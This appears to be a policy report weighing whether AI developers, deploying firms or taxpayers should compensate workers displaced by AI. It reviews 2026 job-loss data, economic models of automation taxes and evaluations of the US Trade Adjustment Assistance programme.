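# Who Should Compensate Workers Displaced by AI: Developers, Deploying Firms or Taxpayers

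## Displaced workers and the three possible payers

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer no longer needs the work, not because of the worker's own conduct. Compensation for workers displaced by artificial intelligence (AI) is money, training or other help for those whose work an AI system now does. Governments have compensated some displaced workers for decades, most often those who lost jobs to imports. In the United States, the idea of doing the same for AI reached the federal agenda only in 2026, and much of the disagreement is about who should pay. The possible payers are the company that developed the AI model, the firm that uses it, and the public through general taxation.

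Compensation is one of several possible responses to displacement by AI. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, sorts these responses into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that soften the harm, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work or the ownership of new wealth. Compensation is a buffer, though some ways of paying for it, such as a tax on AI use, would also act as a brake.

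### From the developer to the worker

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 people to answer customers' questions by phone and chat, and buys an automated support service from a software vendor. The vendor's product sends each question to a language model trained by another company, the model developer. The developer charges the vendor by the token, a small unit of text. The insurer is the deploying firm. Within a year the service answers most routine questions. The insurer dismisses 100 support agents and does not replace another 50 who quit.

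Each party in this chain has different information about the lost jobs. The developer can count every token it sold, but cannot tell whether those tokens replaced an agent or helped one work faster. The insurer knows which posts it closed, but can give any reason it likes for closing them. The state unemployment office learns of the 100 dismissals when people file claims, but does not learn of the 50 empty posts. If the vendor switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use, the developer is no longer paid, but the agents are still out of work. Jobs may also be lost outside the chain if a rival insurer that never bought AI loses customers to its cheaper competitor and lays off its own agents.

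### The legal default

In the United States the cost falls first on the 100 agents. Most American employment is "at will", meaning the employer may end it at any time for any reason not forbidden by statute or contract, and no general rule forbids replacing a person with a machine. Federal law does not require severance pay. The WARN Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closings, but employers that give the notice owe nothing more under the Act. New Jersey and Maine do require severance in some large layoffs or closures, at a week's pay for each year of service, whether or not a machine took over the work.

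The agents have no obvious claim against the developer either. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm between strangers, and selling a product that lets a customer manage with fewer staff is not in itself a wrong.

The agents can usually count on unemployment insurance (UI), a temporary payment to people who have lost a job, which the states finance mainly by taxing employers. Most states pay about half the old wage, subject to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. A union contract can promise more, but just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers have found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. In Britain, by contrast, an employee with two years' service has a statutory right to a redundancy payment when the employer needs fewer people for a particular kind of work. That right would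 cover the insurer's agents without any law about AI.

Nwulu and Adepoju (2026), in *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, call the present arrangement a "responsibility vacuum". They review literature on the United States, Germany, Japan and Singapore and argue that employers, workers and governments must all act at once. Their case for sharing the burden is theoretical, and they don't test which division works best. They also leave out model developers, whom many of the 2026 proposals would require to pay.

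### What a lost job costs the worker

Displaced workers lose much more than a few months' pay. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) linked the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers to information about their employers. It followed people with at least six years in a job who left firms that were shrinking sharply, and compared them with similar workers who stayed employed. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left, fell steeply when they left, and then recovered only partly. Five or six years after leaving, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Even those who found new jobs in similar firms had substantial losses, so changing industry cannot fully explain the drop in earnings.

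Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) uses national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate 20 years of lost earnings, discounted to the time of the layoff, for men with at least three years' tenure who lost jobs in mass layoffs. The loss equalled 1.4 years of former pay for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

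For an agent earning $45,000, a loss of 1.4 years' pay is $63,000, while half pay for 26 weeks comes to about $11,000. The insurer would save $63,000 in wages in about 17 months, before paying for the AI service. These savings may therefore be enough to compensate displaced workers, at least where the AI service is cheap, but competition may force the insurer to pass them on to its customers.

Neither study concerns AI, and both sampled workers who had a lot to lose. Support agents often stay in a job for only a year or two, so many would probably lose less. But laid-off workers in the older studies could often look for the same kind of work at another firm. If AI takes over the same tasks everywhere at once, fewer of those jobs will be available, and the historical figures could be too low. Losses also depend on the strength of the labour market, which favours workers at the end of 2026.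 Unemployment was 4.1% in October, well within the range in which Davis and von Wachter found the smaller loss.

### Three duties a law can impose

A legislature that wants to change the default can impose a duty to warn, a duty to pay a particular worker, or a duty to pay into a fund. These duties require different things of the payer and of the officials who enforce them, though public debate often lumps them together.

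A duty to warn requires the insurer to notify its agents, and perhaps the state, before the jobs end. This costs the insurer little beyond the wages it pays during the notice period, and it gives the agents time to look for other work.

The law can require a particular payer to compensate a particular worker, usually through severance. Someone must then establish that the firm ended the job and, if the law covers only AI, that AI was the reason. A rule that pays only people who lost their jobs for a specified reason is a cause test. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US federal programme of training and income support for workers who lost jobs to imports, had a cause test.

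Under a duty to pay into a fund, the insurer or the developer pays a charge based on something countable, such as payroll, dismissals, revenue or tokens, and a public agency pays people under its own rules. Unemployment insurance already works roughly this way. Because the charge and the payments are separate, lawmakers can set the rules for each independently. For example, a fund financed by AI companies could help every displaced worker, whatever the cause, and general taxation could fund a programme only for workers displaced by AI.

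### AI and jobs in late 2026

The cost of a compensation scheme depends on how many people AI displaces, and nobody has a reliable count. The two most prominent American figures from late 2026 measure different things.

One estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to help workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, not to layoffs.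 In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but across the whole economy it barely changed.

The shortfall is measured against a trend line, so its size depends on the years used to set the trend. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may account for part of it. The pattern in entry-level postings is better evidence of AI's effect because it comes from comparing industries that use AI heavily with the rest, but a shift of a few per cent is modest, and heavy users of AI may differ in other ways. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its main partners include Anthropic, a model developer, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied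 to another.

The other figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work and keeps a monthly tally of announced job cuts and employers' stated reasons for them. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) put the November total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to a summary of the same data on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November 2025, they had attributed 6,280 cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393 from January to November 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since the firm began tracking the category in 2023.

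These are statements by employers, and no one checks them. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors it is automating, which critics call "AI washing", while one that fears bad publicity may call its automation a restructuring. The monthly figures also move too sharply to track the spread of a technology. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to nearly 40% in May, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). CFi.CN's figures put it at about 3% in October, before the jump to 28% in November. A handful of large announcements can produce swings like these. Some of the announced cuts are also years away: Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Total announced cuts for the year were down 41% on 2025 while cuts attributed to AI rose 160%, so employers may be relabelling some cuts they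 would have made anyway.

These numbers are small compared with the whole labour market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the latest weekly figures, the lowest since 1969. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) cites government data showing that employers added 165,000 jobs in October. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States, but it may still have harmed particular people, because a growing economy can create jobs for some workers while others lose theirs. It may also have had a large effect on hiring, which unemployment claims do not capture and which a rule that compensates people for losing a job would struggle to address.

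Forecasts are much higher than the counts. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations, within a range of 6 to 16 million, may need to change jobs over the next decade, even though the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Only about one worker in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. The range is wide because the result depends on how fast firms adopt automation, and the estimate covers other economic trends besides AI. This uncertainty is a reason to test a compensation scheme's budget against several scenarios.

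### Comparing the payers

The developer, the deploying firm and the taxpayer can each be compared on incidence, ease of administration and public consent.

The incidence of a charge is the way its burden is divided among the people it leaves poorer, regardless of who hands over the money. If Congress taxed the developer in the example, the developer might raise its token price, the vendor its fee and the insurer its premiums. Policyholders would then pay part of a tax that voters thought would fall on an AI company. A charge on the insurer could likewise fall on its customers, shareholders or remaining staff.

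A charge is easier to administer when officials can measure what they are charging for and the payer can't easily avoid it. The states already collect payroll taxes from employers and know when a former employee claims benefits. No tax authority has comparable experience with tokens, and collecting from a developer abroad may not be possible. General taxation needs no new collection system, though the agency paying the benefits must still decide who qualifies.

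Public consent means that people accept the use of AI on the terms a compensation scheme offers them. Brookings, averaging several American polls from 2026, reports that about three-quarters of adults fear job losses from AI, and that opinion of AI is far more negative in the United States than in other countries. Compensation might ease that opposition, but Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that full employment should be the priority, with revenue from AI-driven productivity gains paying for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than cash for lost ones. Polls about fear of job loss cannot settle that disagreement or show who respondents think should pay.

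## Arguments for charging each payer

People usually argue that compensation for displaced workers should come from whoever caused the loss, could have avoided it most cheaply, gained from it, can best afford to pay, or authorised the change. These five principles lead to different payers in the case of the insurer that replaced 150 support posts with an AI service.

### Causing the loss and avoiding it

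The insurer has the closest link to the lost jobs, because it alone decided how many agents to keep. Nwulu and Adepoju call employers the primary agents in AI adoption and conclude that employers owe their workers active help beyond what the law requires.

Causation alone is a weak guide to who should pay, because the loss has many causes. The agents might still have their jobs if the developer had never released the model, or if a rival insurer had not cut its premiums first. Courts usually choose among causes by asking who acted wrongly, and here nobody did. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow raises this objection in *Transition Policy* (2003) to the claim that governments must compensate people whom their reforms harm. He notes that theories requiring an injurer to repair the damage arguably apply only where the injurer did something wrong. The objection applies equally to a company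 that sells or buys a lawful product.

Charging whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply removes the need to assign blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this principle prominent in accident law in 1970, reasoning that a party who bears the cost of accidents will take the precautions worth taking. An employer can leave jobs unfilled when people quit, move staff to other work, or introduce the AI service more slowly. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) that companies have the best sense of what new work their employees could retrain for. He adds that American tax rules currently encourage employers to replace workers instead, since a firm pays Social Security contributions for every worker and nothing comparable for AI.

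Developers make an earlier decision about what kind of product to build. Klinova and Bell, in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs their products create, eliminate, improve or worsen. Regulators could then tax products that cut labour costs without raising productivity much. Such products leave little extra wealth for compensation, so Klinova and Bell would rather steer development than redistribute afterwards. Their proposal fits the vendor better than the model developer, because the vendor chooses whether its software answers customers directly or drafts replies for a human agent to check, while the developer's model can do both.

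### Gains, means and authority

It is harder to trace who gains than who decides. Suppose the AI service costs 30% of the wages it replaces. The 150 posts paid $45,000 a year each, or $6.75 million in total, so the insurer would save about $4.7 million a year, and the vendor and developer would share about $2 million in revenue. The insurer would gain most at first. If its rivals buy the same service, competition will push premiums down, and policyholders will receive much of the saving. The developer earns a small amount from this insurer but may sell to thousands of firms.

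Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose charging the company that legally benefits from each automated system, in proportion to the value the system adds. Their scheme needs a ledger that divides the value of every task among people, software, robots, data and other equipment. They illustrate it with an example from urban logistics but have not tried it in a real firm. Even with an accurate ledger, the scheme would not charge the policyholders, and a government would need a broad tax to do so.

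Ability to pay also favours general taxation. A company's size is a poor guide to the wealth of the people who own it, work for it or buy from it, whereas an income tax can take account of each person's means. Kaplow argues more generally that governments should usually address inequality through tax rates and transfer programmes rather than by adjusting other policies. If AI makes the owners of a few developers extremely rich, this reasoning supports taxing those owners' income and capital gains rather than taxing tokens.

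The argument that whoever authorises a change should compensate the workers it displaces is strongest in trade. A legislature that lowers a tariff knows that some workers will lose their jobs so that consumers can pay less, and it makes that choice on the public's behalf. No American legislature voted to put AI into call centres, although public policy has encouraged automation. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) note in *Inefficient Automation* that the US tax system favours it. That gives taxpayers some responsibility, but the insurer's managers authorised this particular deployment.

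### The case against any special duty

All five principles assume that someone owes the agents help because AI took their work. Many economists would dispute this. The insurer may also dismiss agents when a rival with a better website takes its customers, and hardly anyone thinks the rival should compensate them. *Should Trade’s ‘Losers’ be Compensated?*, a paper on free trade, mainly argues that people confuse the costs of taking part in a competitive economy with the loss of something they own. On this view, the agents had a right to wages for the work they did but not to keep their jobs.

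The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The insurer's change would probably pass this test, since at the prices above, two years of savings on a post would cover an agent's estimated loss of $63,000. Kaldor regarded the decision to compensate the losers as political.

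Compensation may also weaken people's reasons to prepare. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that governments should generally not compensate people who lose from a change in the law, just as they ordinarily don't compensate people who lose from changes in technology and markets. In the 2003 paper he gives the example of floods. If the government covers flood losses, people build too much on flood plains because they keep the gains from building there without bearing the losses. Workers who expect a payment when AI replaces them may likewise stay too long in jobs that are about to disappear.

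The objection with the clearest consequences for a compensation scheme is that workers who lose their jobs for different reasons can have the same needs. An agent whom the insurer dismisses because of AI has the same bills and faces the same job market as an agent whom a rival dismisses because it lost customers, but a scheme limited to job losses caused by AI would pay only the first. This is an argument for helping everyone who loses a job, and for raising the money from general taxation or from the payroll taxes that already finance unemployment insurance.

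### Replies to that case

Kaldor's test treats a dollar a shareholder saves as equal to a dollar a dismissed agent loses. Defenders of the test answer that over many changes most people win more often than they lose. That answer is less convincing if the same people lose repeatedly, or if a single loss lasts for much of a working life, as the earnings studies suggest it can.

Kaplow's work is also a weaker argument against helping displaced workers than it first appears. He took the absence of compensation for technological change as a starting point and reasoned from it to legal change, so his article cannot show whether that absence is fair. He later warned against reading some of the article's statements too broadly, and blamed a few of them on "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

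Kaplow's argument also depends on insurance. According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, one of its two central points is that the government need not step in if insurance markets work well, because people can protect themselves. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, found no private market for insurance against changes in the law, and contrasted this with the insurance available against economic change. The contrast may hold for a company that can buy futures contracts, but a support agent cannot buy a policy against the automation of call-centre work. Unemployment insurance is the nearest substitute, and it covers only a small part of a long-lasting loss. Kaplow observes that large companies with many shareholders can absorb risk, while individuals generally want protection from it. His reasoning is therefore stronger against compensating companies than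 against compensating their employees.

A scheme can also limit the damage to incentives. Kaplow suggests that flood insurance could pay according to how high the water rises, whatever the policyholder lost, so that owners who take precautions keep the benefit. A compensation scheme could similarly pay a fixed sum based on a worker's former wage and years of service, so that someone who quickly found a good job would still receive the full amount. Wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one, lacks this advantage because it pays more to people who accept lower wages.

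There is also a political argument for compensation. In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), excerpted in Policy Options, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Trebilcock argues that even beneficial reforms harm people who invested money or acquired skills under the old rules. Governments often win these people's acceptance by paying them, exempting them or phasing in the change. His leading example is the British law of 1833 that abolished slavery in many colonies. Parliament paid plantation owners £20 million, almost 40% of the national budget, and at first freed only children under six. The other enslaved people became "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, he criticises economists who expect politicians to adopt a reform as soon as someone shows it is efficient.

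The example also shows a weakness in the political argument. Parliament compensated the slave owners, who had strong support in the House of Lords, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Payments that buy consent go to people who can obstruct a change, whether or not they deserve the money. Support agents have little power to obstruct, because an insurer can install an AI service without a new law. They would gain some if enough voters demanded limits on AI.

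Kaplow would add that appeals to people's expectations are circular, since people expect compensation only where governments usually provide it. According to Masur and Nash, the legal scholar Daniel Shaviro thinks the best policy might be to compensate losers and charge winners, but he would deny relief to everyone because he doubts that governments can make the winners pay. A charge on developers or deploying firms would be an attempt to make them pay.

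### The AI Layoff Trap

These arguments all concern harm to workers, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers a reason to charge deploying firms that would apply even if a government cared only about profits. A firm that automates a job keeps all the savings in wages. But displaced workers are also customers, and their reduced spending hurts every firm in the market, with most of the damage falling on rivals.

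The model has N identical firms. Each chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each automated task displaces one worker. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and a smaller amount c if AI does it, so automation saves s = w − c. Some tasks are easier to automate than others, and a number k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

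ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms divide sales equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of the loss ℓ, and it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the full loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still hurt it. A tax on each automated task of ℓ(1 − 1/N), the part of the loss that falls on rivals, would lower each firm's rate to the joint-profit rate.

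In a hypothetical example, five insurers pay $45,000 for each post. The example uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values of λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and an AI cost of 30% of the wage.

- The lost sales per automated post are 0.5 × 0.7 × $45,000 = $15,750.
- The insurer that automates the post bears a fifth of this, or $3,150, and its four rivals bear $12,600.
- The corrective tax is $15,750 × (1 − 1/5) = $12,600.

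If k equals the wage, each insurer automates 63% of its tasks without the tax and 35% with it. Automating 35% would maximise the insurers' combined profit. The model covers a single period, so a yearly wage produces a yearly tax.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one sector, wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Relaxing the last two narrows the gap without closing it. For example, if owners spent half their profits in the sector, the five insurers would automate about 58% of their tasks, still well above 35%. The result also requires displaced workers to end up with less income than before. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.

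The most doubtful assumption here is λ, the share of income that workers spend on the sector's own products. The $12,600 tax assumes that support agents spend half their pay on insurance, which they do not. If they spent 2%, the tax would be about $500. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is reasonable, but across a whole economy the saved wages become profits or lower prices, and a central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. The distinctive sign of such a crisis would be falling profits during mass layoffs, which would require faster displacement than has yet occurred.

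The model still helps separate deterring layoffs from compensating workers, two aims that proposals often combine. An insurer that owes $12,600 for each automated post has the same reason to automate less whether the government gives the money to displaced agents, spends it on roads or returns it to insurers as a lump sum. The lump sum would restore the insurers' best joint profit and give the agents nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also treats correcting harmful activity and redistributing its costs as separate purposes of an AI tax.

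The right tax and the right compensation also differ in amount. Each displaced agent in the example loses $31,500 a year after finding other income, and the tax on that agent's post would cover only 40% of the loss. A single insurer would bear the whole fall in sales itself, so the corrective tax would be zero, but its agents would lose just as much. A basic income paid from general revenue doesn't deter automation, and neither does a tax on profits, because neither changes what a firm saves by automating one more task. Severance pay both deters automation and compensates workers to some extent, since it makes each layoff more expensive and replaces part of the worker's income. Paying the tax revenue to displaced workers would also reduce the tax required. If each agent received the tax on the lost post, the rate would settle at $9,000.

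The model includes a price for AI but no separate developer. A token tax on the developer would discourage automation in the same way if the developer passed the whole tax on to the insurer, but it would also discourage uses of AI that help agents keep their jobs.

### Taxing automation during a transition

Other economists support a tax on automation without assuming any fall in demand, because workers have difficulty changing occupation. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs could move out of disrupted work each year. They think it would be better to help workers displaced by technology directly, without distorting production, if a government could identify them. But they doubt that officials can cheaply distinguish these workers from others who lose jobs in the ordinary course of business, so they turn to a tax on the technology.

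Taxing automation keeps it more expensive for a time, which supports the wages of the workers it competes with. The revenue matters less, since in Lehr and Restrepo's basic model the government divides it equally among all households, including those that automation never affected.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reach a similar conclusion on grounds of inequality. In their model, workers choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it, and the tax authority sees people's incomes but not their occupations. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work but cannot borrow enough to live on until then, and firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. A tax can therefore improve efficiency even if the government does not aim to reduce inequality.

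| Study | Reason for the tax | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Existing routine workers cannot change occupation | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, then zero |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow enough | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, near zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers leave disrupted jobs slowly | 7.5% to 10% for 1985–1995, then a gradual phase-out |

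These rates are far lower than the 93% in the five-insurer example, where the tax is $12,600 on an AI service costing $13,500. The taxes in the studies apply to slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the AI Layoff Trap relies on its assumption about spending.

All three studies recommend a temporary tax. Younger people can choose other occupations, so the reason for the tax disappears once the workers whom automation caught in mid-career have moved to other work or retired. A permanent charge on AI companies needs a different justification. A common one is that the charge would replace the payroll taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. Bill Gates argued for a robot tax on these grounds, but in the model of Rebelo and colleagues automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to fill.

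The studies also offer little support for slowing the development of AI. Lehr and Restrepo found no overall benefit from slower technological progress, even without a tax. A small tax on AI use reduces output only slightly, while slower progress deprives everyone of better technology. Their reasoning favours charging for AI use over holding back new models.

Other people bear the cost of these taxes. In Beraja and Zorzi's estimates, the best tax is worth 0.80% of consumption to workers in automated occupations. It costs workers in other occupations 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, and leaves society as a whole 0.20% better off. To help automated workers as much through wage supplements, the government would have to pay them an average of about $20,000 each in present value, and the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The tax looks cheap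 by comparison partly because its costs appear in other people's incomes and not in the federal budget. Beraja and Zorzi also point out that the taxes needed to finance large transfers would do some harm.

The evidence behind these models comes mainly from the automation of routine work since the 1980s, which took decades, while many other occupations grew. If AI spreads faster or affects most occupations at once, displaced workers will have fewer occupations to move into, and a tax that gives them more time to move will help less. None of the models separates the developer from the deploying firm, so they support a charge on the use of automation but don't show which company should pay it.

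The choice between such a charge and direct public payments depends largely on whether officials can identify displaced workers at a reasonable cost. For decades, Trade Adjustment Assistance required officials to identify workers displaced by trade.

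## What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent for compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI. From 1962 until it lapsed in 2022, it helped workers who had lost jobs to imports. It had a reputation as a failure for most of that time. Recent studies suggest that it helped many of the people who used it, but most workers who lost jobs to imports never used it.

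### From petition to payment

Suppose the insurer had moved its 100 support jobs to a call centre in Manila instead of handing the work to AI. Congress first opened TAA to service workers in 2009, so in most years after that the agents could have applied for help. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes the petition process. A group of at least three workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre had to file a petition with the Department of Labor within a year of the layoff. An investigator then decided whether the jobs were lost because of imports, a move abroad, or trouble at a supplier or customer hurt by trade. An approved petition covered everyone who lost a job at that site between a year before the filing and two years after the decision, so workers did not have to prove their cases individually.

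The state then got a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers. Those who wanted help usually had to visit a local office, where staff checked their eligibility (D'Amico and Schochet, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, 2012).

TAA's main benefit was tuition for training, which could last more than two years. The median cost was $7,500 per person a year between 2001 and 2016. About 62% of workers who enrolled took vocational courses, 18% went to community college or studied for another credential, and 15% took remedial classes in basic skills. Fewer than 1% trained on the job with an employer. Career-centre staff gave advice, but workers chose their own courses.

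While they trained, workers received weekly payments equal to their unemployment insurance (UI). Under the 2011 rules, UI and these payments together normally lasted 52 weeks, and people in full-time training could receive another 65. A support agent who had earned $45,000 a year and received half of that in benefits would have collected about $51,000 over the full 117 weeks, against about $11,000 from ordinary UI. To get the extra money, workers had to be in training, have finished it or hold a waiver. A 2002 law also required them to enrol within 8 weeks of the petition's approval or 16 weeks of leaving the job, whichever came later. Some state officials thought this rushed people into poor choices, and states issued so many waivers that the deadline had little effect.

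TAA also offered a tax credit for health insurance, and it covered 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving to take a new job. Few people used the job-search and relocation money, which made up less than 0.1% of spending.

From 2002, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training, as Hyman, Kovak and Leive describe in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). If a 52-year-old agent who had earned $45,000 took a job paying $35,000, the programme would pay half the difference, $5,000 a year, for two years, reaching the $10,000 limit on payments. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

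### The 2012 evaluation

In 2004 the Department of Labor commissioned a large evaluation of TAA from the research organisations Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. The evaluators could not assign TAA at random because the law entitled every worker covered by an approved petition to help.

Researchers compared workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with similar workers who were not. They selected 26 states at random, 25 of which supplied all the data, and took workers covered by petitions that the Department of Labor approved between November 2005 and October 2006. The comparison group consisted of unemployment insurance (UI) claimants in similar areas who had lost jobs at about the same time but were not eligible for TAA. The researchers matched the groups on age, education, health, former pay, years in the job and many other characteristics. Interviewers spoke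 to both groups about two and a half years after their UI claims and again about two years later.

TAA clearly increased enrollment in education and training. About 66% of participants took some, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and the average participant spent about eight times as many weeks on it. Participants worked and earned much less while they studied. They had nearly caught up by the fourth year, when they earned about $3,300 less than unemployment insurance claimants in general and about the same as claimants who had used up their benefits.

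Over the four years, participants had less income than the comparison group, even counting their TAA payments. D'Amico and Schochet estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants bore $26,837 of that loss and everyone else bore the rest, mostly as programme costs. To break even, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until they retired.

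Results depended on age and on how people used the programme. Younger participants had caught up by about the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind after four. The half of participants who took income support without TAA-funded training did worst, although some of them held waivers because they expected to retire soon. Among participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% worked in the one they had trained for.

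D'Amico and Schochet gave several reasons for caution. Participants spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme, which left little time for training to pay off within four years. About half of the trainees finished after the recession of 2007–2009 had begun, whereas people in the comparison group were more likely to have returned to work before it. The groups may also have differed in ways the data did not capture. The figure of minus $53,802 also leaves out any benefit from making trade agreements easier to pass, and D'Amico and Schochet thought that even a modest effect of this kind would outweigh the programme's costs.

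Earlier evaluations had reached similar conclusions. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that Mathematica concluded in 1981 that TAA did little to reduce workers' losses. A later Mathematica study of participants from the late 1980s found no substantial gain in earnings from training in the first three years. Like the 2012 evaluation, those studies compared participants with other unemployed people, but people who sign up for a long retraining programme may have worse prospects than others with the same recorded characteristics.

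### Strict and lenient investigators

Hyman got around this weakness by using the way the Department of Labor handled petitions. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to investigators' workloads, and some investigators approved a much larger share than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval depending on which investigator was available.

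Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions they had approved. An investigator who was ten percentage points more lenient was about six points more likely to approve a given petition. Before their layoffs, workers with lenient investigators closely resembled workers with strict ones, which is consistent with nearly random assignment. Any later difference in earnings was therefore probably an effect of TAA.

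Hyman linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers. Those who got TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years after the petition decision, their cumulative earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers without TAA. About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more often, and the rest from higher pay.

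The annual advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year, but it did not shrink in states where trainees spent longer than average on their courses. Hyman infers that shorter vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees' most common target jobs included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. But D'Amico and Schochet found no relationship between the length of training and later success. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied the length of courses, so the case for longer training is tentative. A retraining scheme for workers displaced by AI would also risk teaching tasks that machines soon take over.

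Workers from counties with high unemployment gained almost twice as much from TAA as those from other counties. In those counties, TAA made workers about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 50 points more likely to change industry. Moving helps when imports have closed a town's main factory, but it would help a support agent less if insurers everywhere bought the same AI service.

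### Why the evaluations disagree

| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers studied | Participants from petitions approved in 2005–2006 | Workers from approved and refused petitions over two decades |
| Compared with | Similar UI claimants with no right to TAA | Similar workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Followed for | About four years after the UI claim | Ten years after the petition decision |
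| Effect on earnings | Lower at first, then about level or $3,300 a year behind | About $10,000 lower during training, about $50,000 higher over ten years |
| Value to society | Minus $53,802 per participant | A return of 0% to 9.1% a year |

The choice of comparison group probably matters most. Workers who quickly found good jobs had no reason to enter TAA, so participants were likely to be people who expected a long search. The 2012 results changed when the evaluators compared participants with claimants who had used up their benefits, which suggests that matching on recorded characteristics had not fully removed this difference. Hyman's estimates also depend on the comparison. After adjustments for industry and other factors, approved workers earned $964 a year less after training than refused workers. The estimate becomes a large gain when Hyman uses only the variation in approval that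 comes from investigators' leniency.

The recession also made TAA's results look worse in the 2012 evaluation, which followed people who lost their jobs at a bad time. The workers in Hyman's study lost their jobs over two decades, so the effects of good and bad years partly balance out.

Four years of follow-up should have been long enough to show some gains if the 2005–2006 participants had done as well as Hyman's workers, whose gains began soon after training ended. Hyman's workers also had losses during training, and a four-year study of them would have missed most of their later gains.

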